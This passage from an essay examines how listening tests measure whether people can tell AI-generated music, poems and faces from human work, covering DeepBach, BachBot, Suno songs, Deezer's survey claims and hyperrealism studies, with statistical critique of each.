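The 50% figure would mean listeners were guessing only if they also attributed about half of Bach's own extracts to Bach. Hadjeres and colleagues report that people with more musical training distinguished the computer's extracts from Bach's more accurately, so at least some of them could hear a difference. All four versions had the same soprano part, so the test covered only the accompaniment. The short extracts are less of a limitation for chorales than they would be for a sonata because, as the researchers note, chorales have no clear long-range structure.

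*Automatic Stylistic Composition of Bach Chorales with Deep LSTM* (Liang, Gotham and colleagues, 2017) describes BachBot, a program intended to write music that an average listener could not distinguish from original Bach. BachBot treats a score as a series of symbols and composes by predicting one symbol after another. The test had 2,336 participants, all unpaid volunteers who found it through social media. They heard complete pieces in pairs, as often as they liked, and chose which was by Bach. In some pairs BachBot had written the whole piece, and in others it had filled in missing voices of a real chorale. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score 50%. "Experts" were music teachers and researchers.

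| Voices written by BachBot | All listeners | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| All four (a new piece) | 51% | 61% |
| Alto, tenor and bass | 65% | 72% |
| Alto and tenor | 73% | 79% |
| Soprano only | 82% | 92% |
| Alto only | 58% | 44% |
| Tenor only | 49% | 57% |
| Bass only | 39% | 60% |

Liang and colleagues put forward the 51% figure for new pieces, which comes from 446 correct answers out of 874. They concluded that there was not enough evidence of a difference from guessing. Their data support the stronger conclusion that listeners as a group were within five percentage points of pure guessing, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47.7% to 54.3%. The paper does not explain why it counts only 874 answers, when two new pieces per participant should have produced 4,672. In the abstract of a talk, *Composing Bach Chorales Using Deep Learning*, Liang puts listeners 5% above guessing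 instead of 1%. In a sample of 874, a result 5% above guessing would have been statistically significant.

BachBot was much easier to tell from Bach when it harmonized an existing melody, the task Bach himself usually faced. Listeners were then right 65% of the time. BachBot filled in missing voices by choosing the likeliest note at each moment, without looking ahead to the fixed notes still to come, and Liang and colleagues think this hurt its results. The comparison was also easier for listeners because they heard each harmonization next to the chorale it came from, whereas each new piece was paired with a randomly chosen chorale. The gap between 51% and 65% may therefore be due as much to the test's design as to the music.

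Liang and colleagues concluded that they had reached their aims and that writing stylistically successful Bach chorales was now a problem "more closed" than open. That conclusion is reasonable if success is judged by the average listener. But someone who wanted to write better chorales would probably have kept going, since experts still recognized the real Bach in 61% of pairs.

### What a listener's guess can measure

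In *The Interrogator as Critic* (2009), Christopher Ariza divided musical Turing tests into two kinds, which Loughran and O'Neill describe in *Generative Music Evaluation* (2016). In a directive test, the judge tells two hidden composers, one human and one machine, what to write, and then decides which is the human. In an output test, the composers submit music without instructions from the judge. The tests of Emmy, DeepBach and BachBot were all output tests. Ariza called both kinds "toy" tests. The MIT course notes trace that term to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who used it for tests of only a fragment of what people can do.

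In both kinds of test, judges may rely on taste as much as on reasoning. Ariza therefore argued that such tests reveal more about the limits of musical judgment than about progress in music-writing systems. BachBot's results partly support this argument. Listeners could easily tell it from Bach when it wrote the soprano, but they often preferred its bass line to his. Liang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because most people listen to the top melody and neglect the bass. *Maxine's Turing Test*, by the ethnomusicologist Ritwik Banerji, instead uses musicians' reactions to an improvising program to study how they understand creativity.

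But Ariza's objection applies less to comparisons between systems. Hadjeres and colleagues tested three models with the same melodies, synthetic organ and pool of listeners, and the more complex models received more "Bach" votes. More than half of DeepBach's extracts received a majority of "Bach" votes, compared with a third for the next-best model. Since everything else was equal, the difference must be due to the models. Such a ranking is good evidence about the systems even if no particular score should count as a pass.

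The MIT notes also state that every musical Turing test carried out had reported a win for the computer, in which case a win means little. But at least one experiment, by Marcus Pearce and Geraint Wiggins, is an exception, because its listeners correctly identified some of the computer's pieces.

A year earlier, François Pachet, who helped build DeepBach, had warned about such tests in *(Manufac) Turing Tests for Music* (Pachet and Roy, 2015). Pachet and Roy point out that people who talk to each other share a great deal of common knowledge, while listeners differ widely in skill, culture and taste. A piece of music also combines melody, rhythm and sound, so a good tune can fail because it is performed poorly. One good piece doesn't show that a program can write a variety of them, but few people want to listen to hundreds. Genres also pose unrelated problems. For example, a bossa nova guitarist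 needs subtle timing, while an hour of lounge music needs a slow build-up. Some listeners are biased against anything they think a computer made. Even within one genre, it is unclear whether a judge should expect a safe tune or a surprising one.

Cope had faced criticism both when people performed Emmy's music and when a machine did. When people played it at a festival, the critic Stephen Smoliar credited the performers with making it music. When Cope released a recording by a computer-controlled piano to show exactly what the program had written, another reviewer complained that it lacked human expression.

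The DeepBach test avoided most of these obstacles by narrowing the question. It covered one genre, used one organ sound and divided the extracts among many people. Its result therefore applies only to the lower voices of chorales. The obstacles Pachet and Roy list are thus difficulties in measurement, and careful researchers can deal with them one at a time, provided they do not go on to claim that a computer can compose "music" in general.

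### Hidden authors and recognizable machines

Alison Pease and Simon Colton, in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity* (2011), give five arguments against using Turing-style tests to judge creative programs, and their objections go beyond the tests' design. Some of the arguments count more than others against the tests as a measure, rather than only against making a pass the goal.

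One objection to the test concerns framing information, which is what an audience is told about who made a work, how and why. Pease and Colton cite a poetry reviewer, Askew, who would find a certain poem about childbirth mediocre if a mother had written it and insightful if a man had. If the author's identity affects how creative a work is, a test that hides the author removes something the judge needs. This is an objection to using the test as a measure of creativity. It doesn't apply when the question is whether a piece matches Bach's style, because the judge can answer that only without knowing who wrote it.

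There is also a good reason to hide the author, which is to protect the program from prejudice. Cope's listeners took back their praise when they learned that a computer had written the music, and he mentions a reviewer who dismissed an Emmy performance in print two weeks before it took place. But hiding the author also withholds legitimate information, and it is hard to see how a test could prevent the prejudice without withholding that information.

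Colton, Cook and colleagues later suggested in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops* that blind tests might even harm the field. When people know nothing about a human artist, they tend to imagine a life for the artist, often a romantic one. They cannot easily do this for software, so the more computer-made works they meet without explanation, the more they may notice that they miss the human connection. Colton and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, but it fits Cope's story, since his listeners speculated about the composer's intentions only while they believed the composer was human. To remedy the problem, they propose that programs should explain their decisions and that people should regard computer-made works as fundamentally different from human ones. Anyone who accepts the second proposal has no reason to want the two to be indistinguishable.

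Pease and Colton's argument about style supports the same conclusion. We can often tell a child's work from an adult's, and could surely tell a lawn decorated by a bowerbird from one decorated by a person. Nobody considers the child or the bird less creative simply for being recognizable. Pease and Colton see no reason to treat computers differently, and they call the view that only biological creativity is worth studying "carbon fascism." They acknowledge that the argument depends on a researcher's purpose, since someone modeling human composers does want human-like results.

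As with Turing's game, this matters more when the test is a target than when it is only a measure. If a program finds a harmony that sounds good but that no human composer would have written, a developer trying to pass the test has to remove it.

Surface tricks are likewise mainly a problem when the goal is to pass as human. Pease and Colton give the example of using random numbers to make a computer's lines wobble as if drawn by hand. Hofstadter called this "Artificial Wiggliness" and suspected that it explained much of the artistic insight people saw in AARON, the artist Harold Cohen's drawing program. A developer who wants a program to pass has good reason to keep such tricks, but an experimenter can remove some of them, as the DeepBach and BachBot teams did by playing human and computer music with the same synthetic instrument.

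### Pastiche and originality

Pease and Colton's most serious objection is that the test encourages pastiche, new work that imitates an existing style without changing it. A photo filter can make any snapshot look Impressionist, but it would be odd to call the filter creative, because it introduces no new method or aesthetic. They fear that researchers who want their programs to pass the test will write more programs like the filter.

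To leave the best possible judge guessing whether a piece came from Bach or a machine, the machine would have to produce each possible piece with the same probability as Bach. If it produces a piece that Bach would have been very unlikely to write, the judge's task becomes easier, however good the piece is. Igor Stravinsky saw the difficulty as a composer. The Independent quotes him as saying that he expected to try something different once a computer had quantified his musical characteristics.

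A program would also pass a listening test by copying Bach outright. If it played one of his lesser-known chorales note for note, most listeners could only guess whether Bach or a computer wrote it. Hadjeres and colleagues write that DeepBach harmonizes melodies without plagiarism, but their listening test could not have shown this, nor could any other test that measures only whether a piece sounds like Bach.

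Pearce and Wiggins have the best answer to the charge of pastiche. They proposed the discrimination test so that evaluations of composing programs could be objective and could come out negative. As Pease and Colton describe the experiments, listeners judged segments of human and computer music and identified computer pieces that were too strange or too predictable. Pearce and Wiggins concluded that the test rewards an appropriate amount of novelty. A program that only strings together a composer's favorite formulas should therefore fail.

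They also argue that composers do much of their creative work within an existing style. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes "exploratory" creativity, which works within a set of rules, from "transformational" creativity, which changes them. They quote a reply to Boden by a critic named Garnham, who observed that the composers of the greatest symphonies did not invent the symphony. Bach's chorales are an even clearer case, since he did not write most of their tunes. Cope adds that composers have always deliberately quoted themselves and others, and he complains that critics who hear a familiar phrase in Emmy's music immediately call the whole piece pastiche.

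This defense works for the test as a measure of exploratory creativity. A program needs more than clichés to pass, and even a style as strict as that of the chorales leaves plenty of room for good and bad music. But the test rewards only as much novelty as the style already contains. A program that surprised its listeners more than Bach does would fail, as would one that surprised them less. Using the test as a target therefore pushes developers toward existing styles, though not toward the dullest examples.

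Bach could judge whether a piece was good and reject a weak harmonization. Agres, Forth and Wiggins (2017) distinguish generative models of music from creative ones and point out that many sophisticated generative models have no element of reflection or evaluation. Both kinds get the same score on a discrimination test if their music sounds the same. Wiggins himself helped to devise the test.

In a later study described by Loughran and O'Neill, Pearce and colleagues asked experienced listeners to judge chorales generated by three computational methods, then analyzed the judgments statistically to find ways to improve the systems. They concluded that composing chorales still presented significant challenges. Developers can learn more from such a study than from a 51% score, which mostly gives them a reason to stop improving the system.

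### Letting the judge ask for something

None of these tests lets the judge question the composer, which Pease and Colton consider the tests' greatest weakness. They suggest that a judge could ask an art program to draw something warm, to change the rules of Impressionism and work within the new style, or to show its best painting and explain why it is good. Stored fragments would not help a program much with the last two requests.

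Pease and Colton's final objection is that this version of the test is too hard. In 2011 no program came close to passing, so the test could not show whether a new version of a program was more creative than the old one. This objection is much weaker now, because general-purpose AI systems can attempt every request on the list, and researchers could run the test and compare the results. But a pass-or-fail verdict still reveals little about small improvements, which is why Pease and Colton proposed two descriptive schemes, the FACE and IDEA models.

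Pachet and Roy propose several musical tests that restore interaction. In their "jazz gig", a pianist, a bassist and a drummer improvise together without seeing one another, then say which of the others were machines. A suspicious player can set traps, such as suddenly doubling the time or repeating a pattern to see whether the others respond. This is much closer to Turing's interrogation than a vote on recordings is.

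A program that plays with people may also need to behave like a person. In *Evaluation of live human-computer music-making* (2008), Stowell, Robertson and colleagues designed a Turing-style test specifically for live systems meant to respond as a human musician would. If a drummer needs an accompanist that follows tempo changes the way a person does, a test showing that the drummer cannot tell the program from a person is useful. The objections to making indistinguishability the target are weakest here, because the musician wants the human-like behavior for its own sake.

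### Human level as a ceiling

The best result a program can get in a discrimination test is for judges to do no better than chance. Loughran and O'Neill ask why anyone would want to stop there. They see no reason to think that the average human mind is the upper limit of intelligence, so a program built only to pass for a human composer may fall short of what it could do. Human judges also bring expectations to the test. In one listening test, music technology students reported hearing synthesized notes, although all the notes were recordings of real instruments.

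When BachBot wrote only the bass line, listeners chose its version as the real Bach in 61% of pairs. Its bass lines may have been better than Bach's, or only closer to what people imagine Bach to be like. Asking listeners which version is by Bach cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the test could miss an improvement. To find out, a researcher would have to ask which version people preferred.

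Loughran and O'Neill would go further and reduce the role of human judges. They describe an experimental system that evolves a population of software critics and scores each one by how closely its evaluations match the others'. They admit that the resulting music might not be good by human standards and ask whether that matters. It surely does if people are supposed to listen to it. The software critics could agree even if the music were noise, and Loughran and O'Neill say they are not proposing music for computers. Their argument against human level as a target is persuasive, but it doesn't show that human listeners are the wrong judges.

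Boden's version of the test still relies on human judges. As Pease and Colton quote it, an artistic program passes if its work is indistinguishable from a human's "and/or" if people see as much aesthetic value in it, so even a work that everyone recognizes as a computer's can pass. Boden counted Emmy among the programs that had passed, along with AARON and *Starfish*, an animated creature that seemed to live inside a glass table and reacted to visitors. She claimed only that Emmy's Mozart was indistinguishable from human imitations of Mozart, which is a lower standard than matching Mozart himself.

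Pease and Colton consider these criteria useful but object to the name, because a test that a program can pass without being mistaken for a human has little to do with Turing. They also point out that people conceived, designed and programmed *Starfish*, and that the software did nothing one would ordinarily call imaginative. Boden's second criterion measures how much people value a work but does not determine how much credit the machine deserves. Pachet and Roy's busking test has the same limitation. It compares how many Paris metro passengers stop for the program and for human musicians, and how much money they give.

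## Listening tests of songs from commercial AI generators

Services such as Suno and Udio turn a typed description into a finished recording, with lyrics and a singer if the user wants them. This gives listeners far more to go on than in the tests of DeepBach and BachBot, where they heard only notes on a synthetic instrument. Still, two findings from 2025 seemed to show that people can no longer tell AI songs from human ones. Brazilian researchers reported that listeners picked out the AI song only 53% of the time when it was paired with a random human song, but that figure leaves out many of the listeners' answers. The French streaming service Deezer announced that 97% of people could not tell the difference, which is a worse result than people would get by guessing.

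### Suno songs from Reddit

Researchers who generate the AI music for their own experiment can end up choosing unusually good or bad examples. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using songs that people had posted to a Reddit forum for Suno users between July 2023 and February 2025. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of music by independent artists on the site Jamendo, four years before Suno's release. The Suno songs are still not an average sample, since people probably post the ones they like best.

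Each participant judged four pairs, each with one AI song and one human song. For two of the pairs, the software picked songs at random from five AI songs and five human songs in different genres, so a metal song could appear next to a pop song. The other two came from a set of ten pairs that sounded alike. The researchers built this set by using an audio model to measure the similarity between songs of the same genre, then choosing by hand among the closest matches. For every pair, participants could answer that the first song was AI, the second was, both were, neither was, or they couldn't say.

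A fifth pair, included as an attention check, set the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony against an AI song identified in its first line as not human. Of the 653 people who logged in, 504 reached this pair, and 337 both knew the Beethoven and answered correctly. The researchers also dropped 29 people who already knew one of the other songs, leaving 308 participants and 1,232 answers.

When participants named one song as the AI song, they were right 53% of the time on random pairs and 66% on similar pairs. Scientific American reported the 53% simply as how often participants "chose correctly", but participants named a single song in only 57% of their answers. In the rest they said that both songs were AI (20%), that neither was (16%) or that they couldn't say (7%), and all of these answers were wrong. Over both kinds of pairs, the success rate when people named a song was 60%, so the share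 of all answers that were correct was

0.57 × 0.60 ≈ 34%.

A person choosing among the five answers at random would score 20%. A person who named a single song as often as these participants did, but chose which one at random, would score 28.5%. The participants scored 34%, slightly better than guessing. If the test had allowed only two answers, and everyone who was undecided had guessed, the score would have been about 56%. The same listeners could therefore score 34%, 56% or 60%, depending on which answers the test allows and which ones the researchers count.

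The data behind the 53% are too limited to support Figueiredo and colleagues' conclusion that listeners cannot tell AI songs from human ones in random pairs. If participants named a song equally often for both kinds of pairs, the figure comes from about 350 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 58%. It also depends on only five AI songs. Another five might have given a different result, and recruiting more listeners would not have reduced that uncertainty.

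The choice of songs also weakens the study's main claim, that similarity between the two songs in a pair helps listeners identify the AI one. The claim is plausible because two songs in the same style differ in fewer ways unrelated to AI. BachBot's harmonizations were likewise easier to spot next to the chorales they came from. But the researchers chose the similar pairs separately from the random pool, so the AI songs in the similar pairs may have been less convincing. In their fullest statistical model, which accounts for some pairs being harder than others, the effect of similarity has a p-value of 0.0999, above the usual 0.05 threshold. In a simpler model that doesn't account for this, the p-value is 0.0005. Listeners could clearly identify the AI song in some pairs, but it is less clear that similarity was the reason.

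### What the better listeners noticed

Other things being equal, participants who knew about AI music services had more than twice the odds of a correct answer. Those who had played an instrument for over ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of those who had played for less than a year. Older participants did worse. Five to ten years of formal music lessons also seemed to make people worse, but only when the model included instrumental experience, because the two overlap so much. In Jones and Bergen's chatbot games, by contrast, knowing about language models gave judges no reliable advantage.

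The participants could also explain their answers, and 140 of them left 317 comments, most often about voices and lyrics. They gave much the same kinds of reasons for calling a song AI as for calling it human, but comments about the voice, the sound or the technical quality were more common when the answer was right. One person noticed a singer who never seemed to breathe, and another noticed a noise at the end of each word. Lyrics are not among the clues that Figueiredo and colleagues found helpful. Several people assumed that silly or incoherent lyrics must come from a machine, but pop songs written by humans can have such lyrics too.

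Some of the listeners who relied on sound quality may have been hearing differences in bit rate or recording rather than signs of AI. The AI files had a lower bit rate than the Jamendo files (192 against 320 kilobits per second), and the researchers had no control over how the human artists recorded their songs. They argue that the bit rates made no difference because people did no better than chance on the random pairs, but this argument doesn't apply to the similar pairs, on which people did better than chance.

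Figueiredo and colleagues set out to study listeners rather than to promote a model. They note that developers commonly count it as a success when people confuse a new model's songs with human ones, and that their own list of cues could help make AI music either harder or easier to recognize. Removing some of the cues, such as a noise after every word, would improve the recording as well as help fool listeners. But one participant thought that a song was "too perfect" to be human. To fool that listener, the developer would have to make the song worse, much as Turing's machine had to make mistakes in arithmetic.

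### The claim that 97% of people cannot tell

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries online for Deezer. The survey began with a listening test of three clips, two AI and one human. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% "couldn't tell the difference", and Reuters' *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) called the figure "staggering". *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2025) cites it as a finding that 97% of participants could not distinguish AI music from human music by ear.

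The test was stricter than these descriptions suggest. O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, an article for the technology site The Verge, that participants had to say which of the clips, if any, were entirely AI-generated, and that Deezer and Ipsos failed anyone who made a single mistake. Under that rule, someone who judges each clip correctly 80% of the time would get all three right only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

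People who hear no difference at all should sometimes pass by luck. If they toss a coin for each clip, the chance of getting all three right is

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8,

or 12.5%. Out of 9,000 people, about 1,125 should have passed. Only about 270 did. A result that far below guessing can't be explained by people guessing between "AI" and "human", so something else was going on.

Participants may have been able to answer "don't know". Deezer's announcement gives neither the exact question nor the permitted answers. If each clip had three possible answers and people chose among them at random, 1/27 of people, or 3.7%, would pass, which is close to the actual result. People would then have failed the test for saying they were unsure.

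Another possibility is that one of the clips misled almost everybody. Suppose 90% of people misjudged one clip and had a 55% chance of being right on each of the others. Then 0.10 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 3%, would pass. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three clips were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. An old recording by a band they didn't know could have misled people. Some may also have assumed that only one of the three clips was AI, which made them certain to fail because two were.

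O'Brien got the clips from Deezer and played them to ten people with the same instructions. They judged 43% of the clips correctly, and one person got all three right. Both results are about what guessing would produce, but 30 judgments are too few to rule out that the listeners were modestly better or worse than chance. Several said that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and answered "human". Deezer's scoring would count them as unable to hear a difference that they had in fact heard.

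Deezer could settle much of this by publishing the percentage of correct answers for each clip. Even then, the test would cover only three clips, which is very few to represent all AI music, however many people hear them. Deezer's test isn't good evidence that most people struggle to recognize AI songs, though that may well be true. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it has licensed its detection software to other music businesses since January 2026 (Deezer, 2026).

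The test may also have affected answers to the rest of the survey. Participants learned their results, and 52% said they felt uncomfortable about being unable to tell the difference. 80% agreed that services should clearly label fully AI-generated music. Some might have been less concerned if they had not just failed the test.

### Human music that listeners take for AI

Someone who failed Deezer's test may have mistaken an AI song for a human one or the Juicy Lucy song for AI, and the result doesn't show which. Only the second kind of mistake was possible in an experiment by Shank and colleagues (2023), because every excerpt was by a human composer. Sun, a PhD student in computer music at UC San Diego, describes the experiment in a 2026 article for the student newspaper. Listeners had to say whether each piece was by a person or an AI. They usually judged the classical pieces correctly but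 more often called the electronic ones AI, because they expected AI music to be repetitive and full of loops. They said they had relied on tempo, dynamic range and the clarity of the rhythm, which couldn't have helped because none of the music was AI-generated.

If the researchers had used AI-made electronic music, the same prejudice would have produced many correct answers and made these listeners look perceptive. A test therefore needs human music of the same genre for comparison. Sun reports a similar result from a disguised test of jazz and folk tunes in 2023. Participants confidently cited complexity, repetition and melodic structure as their reasons, but these features did not consistently match who had written the tunes. Sun's interest has since shifted from whether people can tell who wrote a tune to what they expect to hear.

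Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri found an even stronger version of the mistake in an experiment with 152 people in September 2024. They gave Suno and a human producer the same two written briefs, one for a calm instrumental piece and one for an upbeat one. About a third of the participants heard the four pieces without labels and had to say which were human. Of these, 57% were right about the upbeat pair, but only 14% were right about the calm pair, and 80% took the calm human piece for AI. These listeners evidently heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, as did the judges who picked GPT-4.5 over a real person. The brief for the calm piece asked for ambient synthesizers and "ethereal effects", and the producer worked with digital instruments, so the human piece may have sounded the way people expect machine-made music to sound.

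### Liking a piece, and being moved by it

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri were mainly interested in whether the music served its purpose. The human producer was from Myndstream, a company that makes music for relaxation and wellbeing. The researchers asked participants which piece in each pair they preferred and which better conveyed the intended mood. Slightly more people preferred the AI pieces (51%, against 43% for the human ones), but 59% found the human pieces more effective at conveying the mood, against 34% for the AI pieces. Of the 20 people who heard the upbeat pieces without labels and preferred the AI one, 13 still said that the human piece conveyed the mood better.

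A test of indistinguishability would miss this. The calm AI piece passed as human with most listeners, so a developer with that target would have met it without finding out whether the piece helped people relax. But the experiment can't show that human music is more effective in general, because it had only one human and one AI piece for each mood. Ray Chaudhuri also works for Myndstream, which has an interest in the result. The researchers used Suno's first output, whereas a user would often generate several versions and keep the best.

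Labels changed which piece people preferred, but made no significant difference to which they found more effective. With correct labels, 41% preferred the calm AI piece. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the AI piece was labeled as human, 72% preferred it. The researchers warned all participants that some labels might be wrong, and told the second group about the swap afterwards.

Of the 34 people who heard the calm pieces without labels and preferred the AI piece, 32 believed that a person had written it. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri suggest that this apparent preference for AI may be a preference for music that people think is human. It is equally possible that people assume a human wrote whichever piece they like. The figure of 32 out of 34 is also less striking than it looks, because about three quarters of everyone who heard the calm pieces without labels thought a person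 had written the AI piece.

In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) used AI music throughout and varied only what they told participants about it. They generated 76 instrumental excerpts with Suno and Stable Audio and divided 178 participants into three groups. They told one group that the music was by AI, another that it came from movie soundtracks, and the third that it was a mixture of human and AI music. They asked the third group to say which excerpts were human and which were AI.

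The group that believed the music came from soundtracks gave it an average rating of 3.18 out of 5, compared with 2.88 from the group that knew it was AI and 2.87 from the group that expected a mixture. The gap between the first two groups supports the usual view that people rate music lower when they think a machine made it. But the soundtrack story may instead have raised the ratings, because "soundtrack" suggests a professional composer and a film that somebody thought the music was good enough for. If the usual view is right, the mixture group's rating suggests that merely suspecting AI may have lowered ratings as much as being certain of it.

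When Stammer and colleagues took account of participants' personalities and attitudes to AI, the gap between the soundtrack and AI groups was no longer statistically significant. Their conclusion that attitudes explain most of the effect goes too far, because the estimated gap was still 0.21 points, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.43. The label may therefore have had no effect or roughly the effect they first measured. Random assignment should also have made attitudes about equal in each group. Attitudes are a good explanation of why people within a group disagreed, and people who were positive about AI liked the music more. Oddly, this was so even when nobody had told them it was AI.

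Earlier experiments on labels give mixed results. Stammer and colleagues review several that found no bias against AI music, including one with live string-quartet pieces and another with pop. Others found a bias, including among players of Irish folk music, who may care more than most about tradition. Shank and colleagues found that naming an AI as the composer made people like classical pieces less but had no effect for electronic ones. In a 2024 experiment by Ansani and colleagues, people rated identical piano performances higher when they believed the pianist was human, and reported musical differences that did not exist.

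Someone who makes AI music could fairly reply that all of this is prejudice, and that a blind comparison is the right test. AI songs can do well in one. Figueiredo and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Grötschla and colleagues generated AI songs from the descriptive tags of songs in the Jamendo collection and asked people which they preferred. Participants generally preferred the AI songs. This is a better result for the generators than any score on a discrimination test, which can show at most that AI songs match human ones. However, the human songs were by independent artists on a free music site, not the songs that people play most, and the researchers had curated the AI songs by hand.

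Stammer and colleagues offer the makers some further support. In the group that expected a mixture, people tended to prefer the excerpts that seemed more human, with a strong correlation of 0.78. Suno's excerpts scored higher than Stable Audio's on both counts. A developer could cite this as evidence that sounding human is a fair stand-in for sounding good, although better recordings would score higher on both questions even if listeners cared only about quality, and people may assume that music they enjoy was composed by a human.

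Whether a song's origin should matter is partly up to the listener. One participant in Stammer and colleagues' study wrote, "If it sounds good then I don't mind if it was artificially generated". Others said that the artist's personality or the history behind a song influenced how they heard it, or objected that AI companies had used musicians' work without consent. For these listeners, knowing a song's origin is part of what they value, and a blind test removes that information. The makers' reply therefore holds for audio quality, but it doesn't show that people are wrong to want to know the source.

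None of these experiments used a generator from 2026, and newer systems may be harder to recognize or more moving. Some recent work tests whether software can tell AI music from human music. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) describe AI music as nearly indistinguishable from human compositions, but they test 11 automated detectors rather than listeners, using more than 361,000 tracks that include the output of ten generators. They also test the detectors on tracks that have been compressed or deliberately altered to escape detection. A high score for a detector would not show whether people can hear the difference.

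### Uploads and listeners on Deezer

Deezer's figures give some idea of how much people want music that passes as human. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks made up 1% to 3% of all streams, including those by bots. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Uploaders typically commit this fraud by using automated accounts to play their own tracks and collect royalties. Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from its payments.

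If 85% of AI-track streams were still fraudulent in October 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks made up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. This suggests that many uploaders don't need anyone to like their music, only for it to seem ordinary enough to stay on the service while bots play it. Making music indistinguishable from human work serves that purpose well.

Comparing AI music's half of uploads with its 1–3% of streams still exaggerates how unpopular it is. New uploads compete with the whole catalogue, including decades of famous songs, and most new human tracks presumably attract few listeners too. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so people mostly have to search for them. AI music's share of streams is growing, from about 0.5% a year earlier, according to Deezer. AI uploads were then just over 50,000 a day, so AI streams have grown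 faster than uploads, though bots may account for some of the growth. A few AI acts have found a large audience. Figueiredo and colleagues mention the Velvet Sundown, a project that releases only AI music and has had millions of streams.

People may also be listening to AI music without knowing it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports a second Ipsos survey in which 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But when Deezer checked the libraries of over 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, it found at least one such track in 57% of them. Deezer presents this as a gap between what listeners think and what is true. There probably is such a gap, but the two figures describe different people, and a library needed only one such track to be counted.

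The 57% figure is also very sensitive to errors by Deezer's detector. Suppose the detector wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 human-made tracks. It would find at least one "AI track" in 63% of libraries of 1,000 human-made songs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The real error rate may be far lower, but unless it is known, nobody can tell how many of these listeners had AI music in their playlists.

When the detector is right, these are the clearest cases of deception among commercial AI songs. Participants in the listening tests knew that some of the music might be AI, whereas a person who adds a song to a playlist usually has no reason to wonder. Discovering that a song is AI doesn't always bother people, though. In the 2026 survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down from 66% the year before. But 41% wanted to be able to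 filter it out.

Deezer has begun to act on both the uploads and the demand for a filter. Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (2026) reported in July that the company would delete tracks that were linked to fraud or that nobody had played for months. Deezer already labels the AI tracks it detects, and it planned to add a switch in December 2026 that removes them from a user's search results. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026) reports that the switch does not cover songs people made with some help from AI, which are harder to detect.

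Listening tests that offer only "human" and "AI" as choices also have no correct answer for a song that a person wrote and sang and a program mixed. In the 2026 survey, 45% of people accepted a favorite artist using AI for production, mixing or mastering, while 54% objected to the artist using it to make a whole track with little human input.

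## Poems and faces judged human more often than real ones

People sometimes do worse than chance at telling a machine's work from a person's, because they judge the machine's work to be human more often. This effect is called hyperrealism. The best-known examples are poems by ChatGPT-3.5 and portraits by the image generator StyleGAN2. Both systems are now old, and experiments with newer ones have given mixed results.

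### ChatGPT-3.5 against ten poets

Porter and Machery (2024) recruited 1,634 people in the United States for *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. Each participant read five poems by one of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky, and five short poems that ChatGPT-3.5 was asked to write in that poet's style. The researchers used the first five poems the model produced for each poet and avoided the poet's ten most popular works.

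Participants were right 46.6% of the time. Since half the poems were real, they called the AI poems human about 7 percentage points more often than the real ones. The gap is small, but with 16,340 answers it is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants with more experience of poetry did no better, though there were few of them, since 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less.

In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems, five of each kind. The researchers told one group that all the poems were by humans and another that all were by AI. A third group was told nothing and guessed the author after rating each poem. People who believed the poems were by AI rated their overall quality 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who believed they were by humans. Yet every AI poem scored higher than every human poem, and the average difference was about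 a point. The AI poems had a clear lead on all of the 14 qualities rated except originality.

Porter and Machery think readers liked the AI poems because the poems were easy to follow. The readers did not expect to like a machine's poems, so they took their enjoyment as a sign that a person had written them. When explaining their guesses, participants in the first experiment used phrases like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI ones. One of the human poems in the second experiment was T. S. Eliot's satire on the readers of a Boston newspaper that no longer exists. When the researchers took readers' ratings of the poems into account, the AI poems were no longer more likely to be judged human.

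The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the word "indistinguishable". In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), he attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line verses rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule sorts about 88% of the poems correctly. Davis devised it after seeing the poems, so it might do worse on new ones, but it also correctly classifies 85% of the 702 poems in a printed anthology. The readers therefore missed a large difference. They were not always wrong to say "human", though, because one of ChatGPT's Chaucer imitations was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*.

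### White faces from StyleGAN2

A year earlier, *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) had found a larger effect with faces. Each of 124 White Americans saw 50 AI faces and 50 real ones, all of White people. Participants called 66% of the AI faces human, but only 51% of the real ones. Those who made the most mistakes about AI faces tended to be the most confident.

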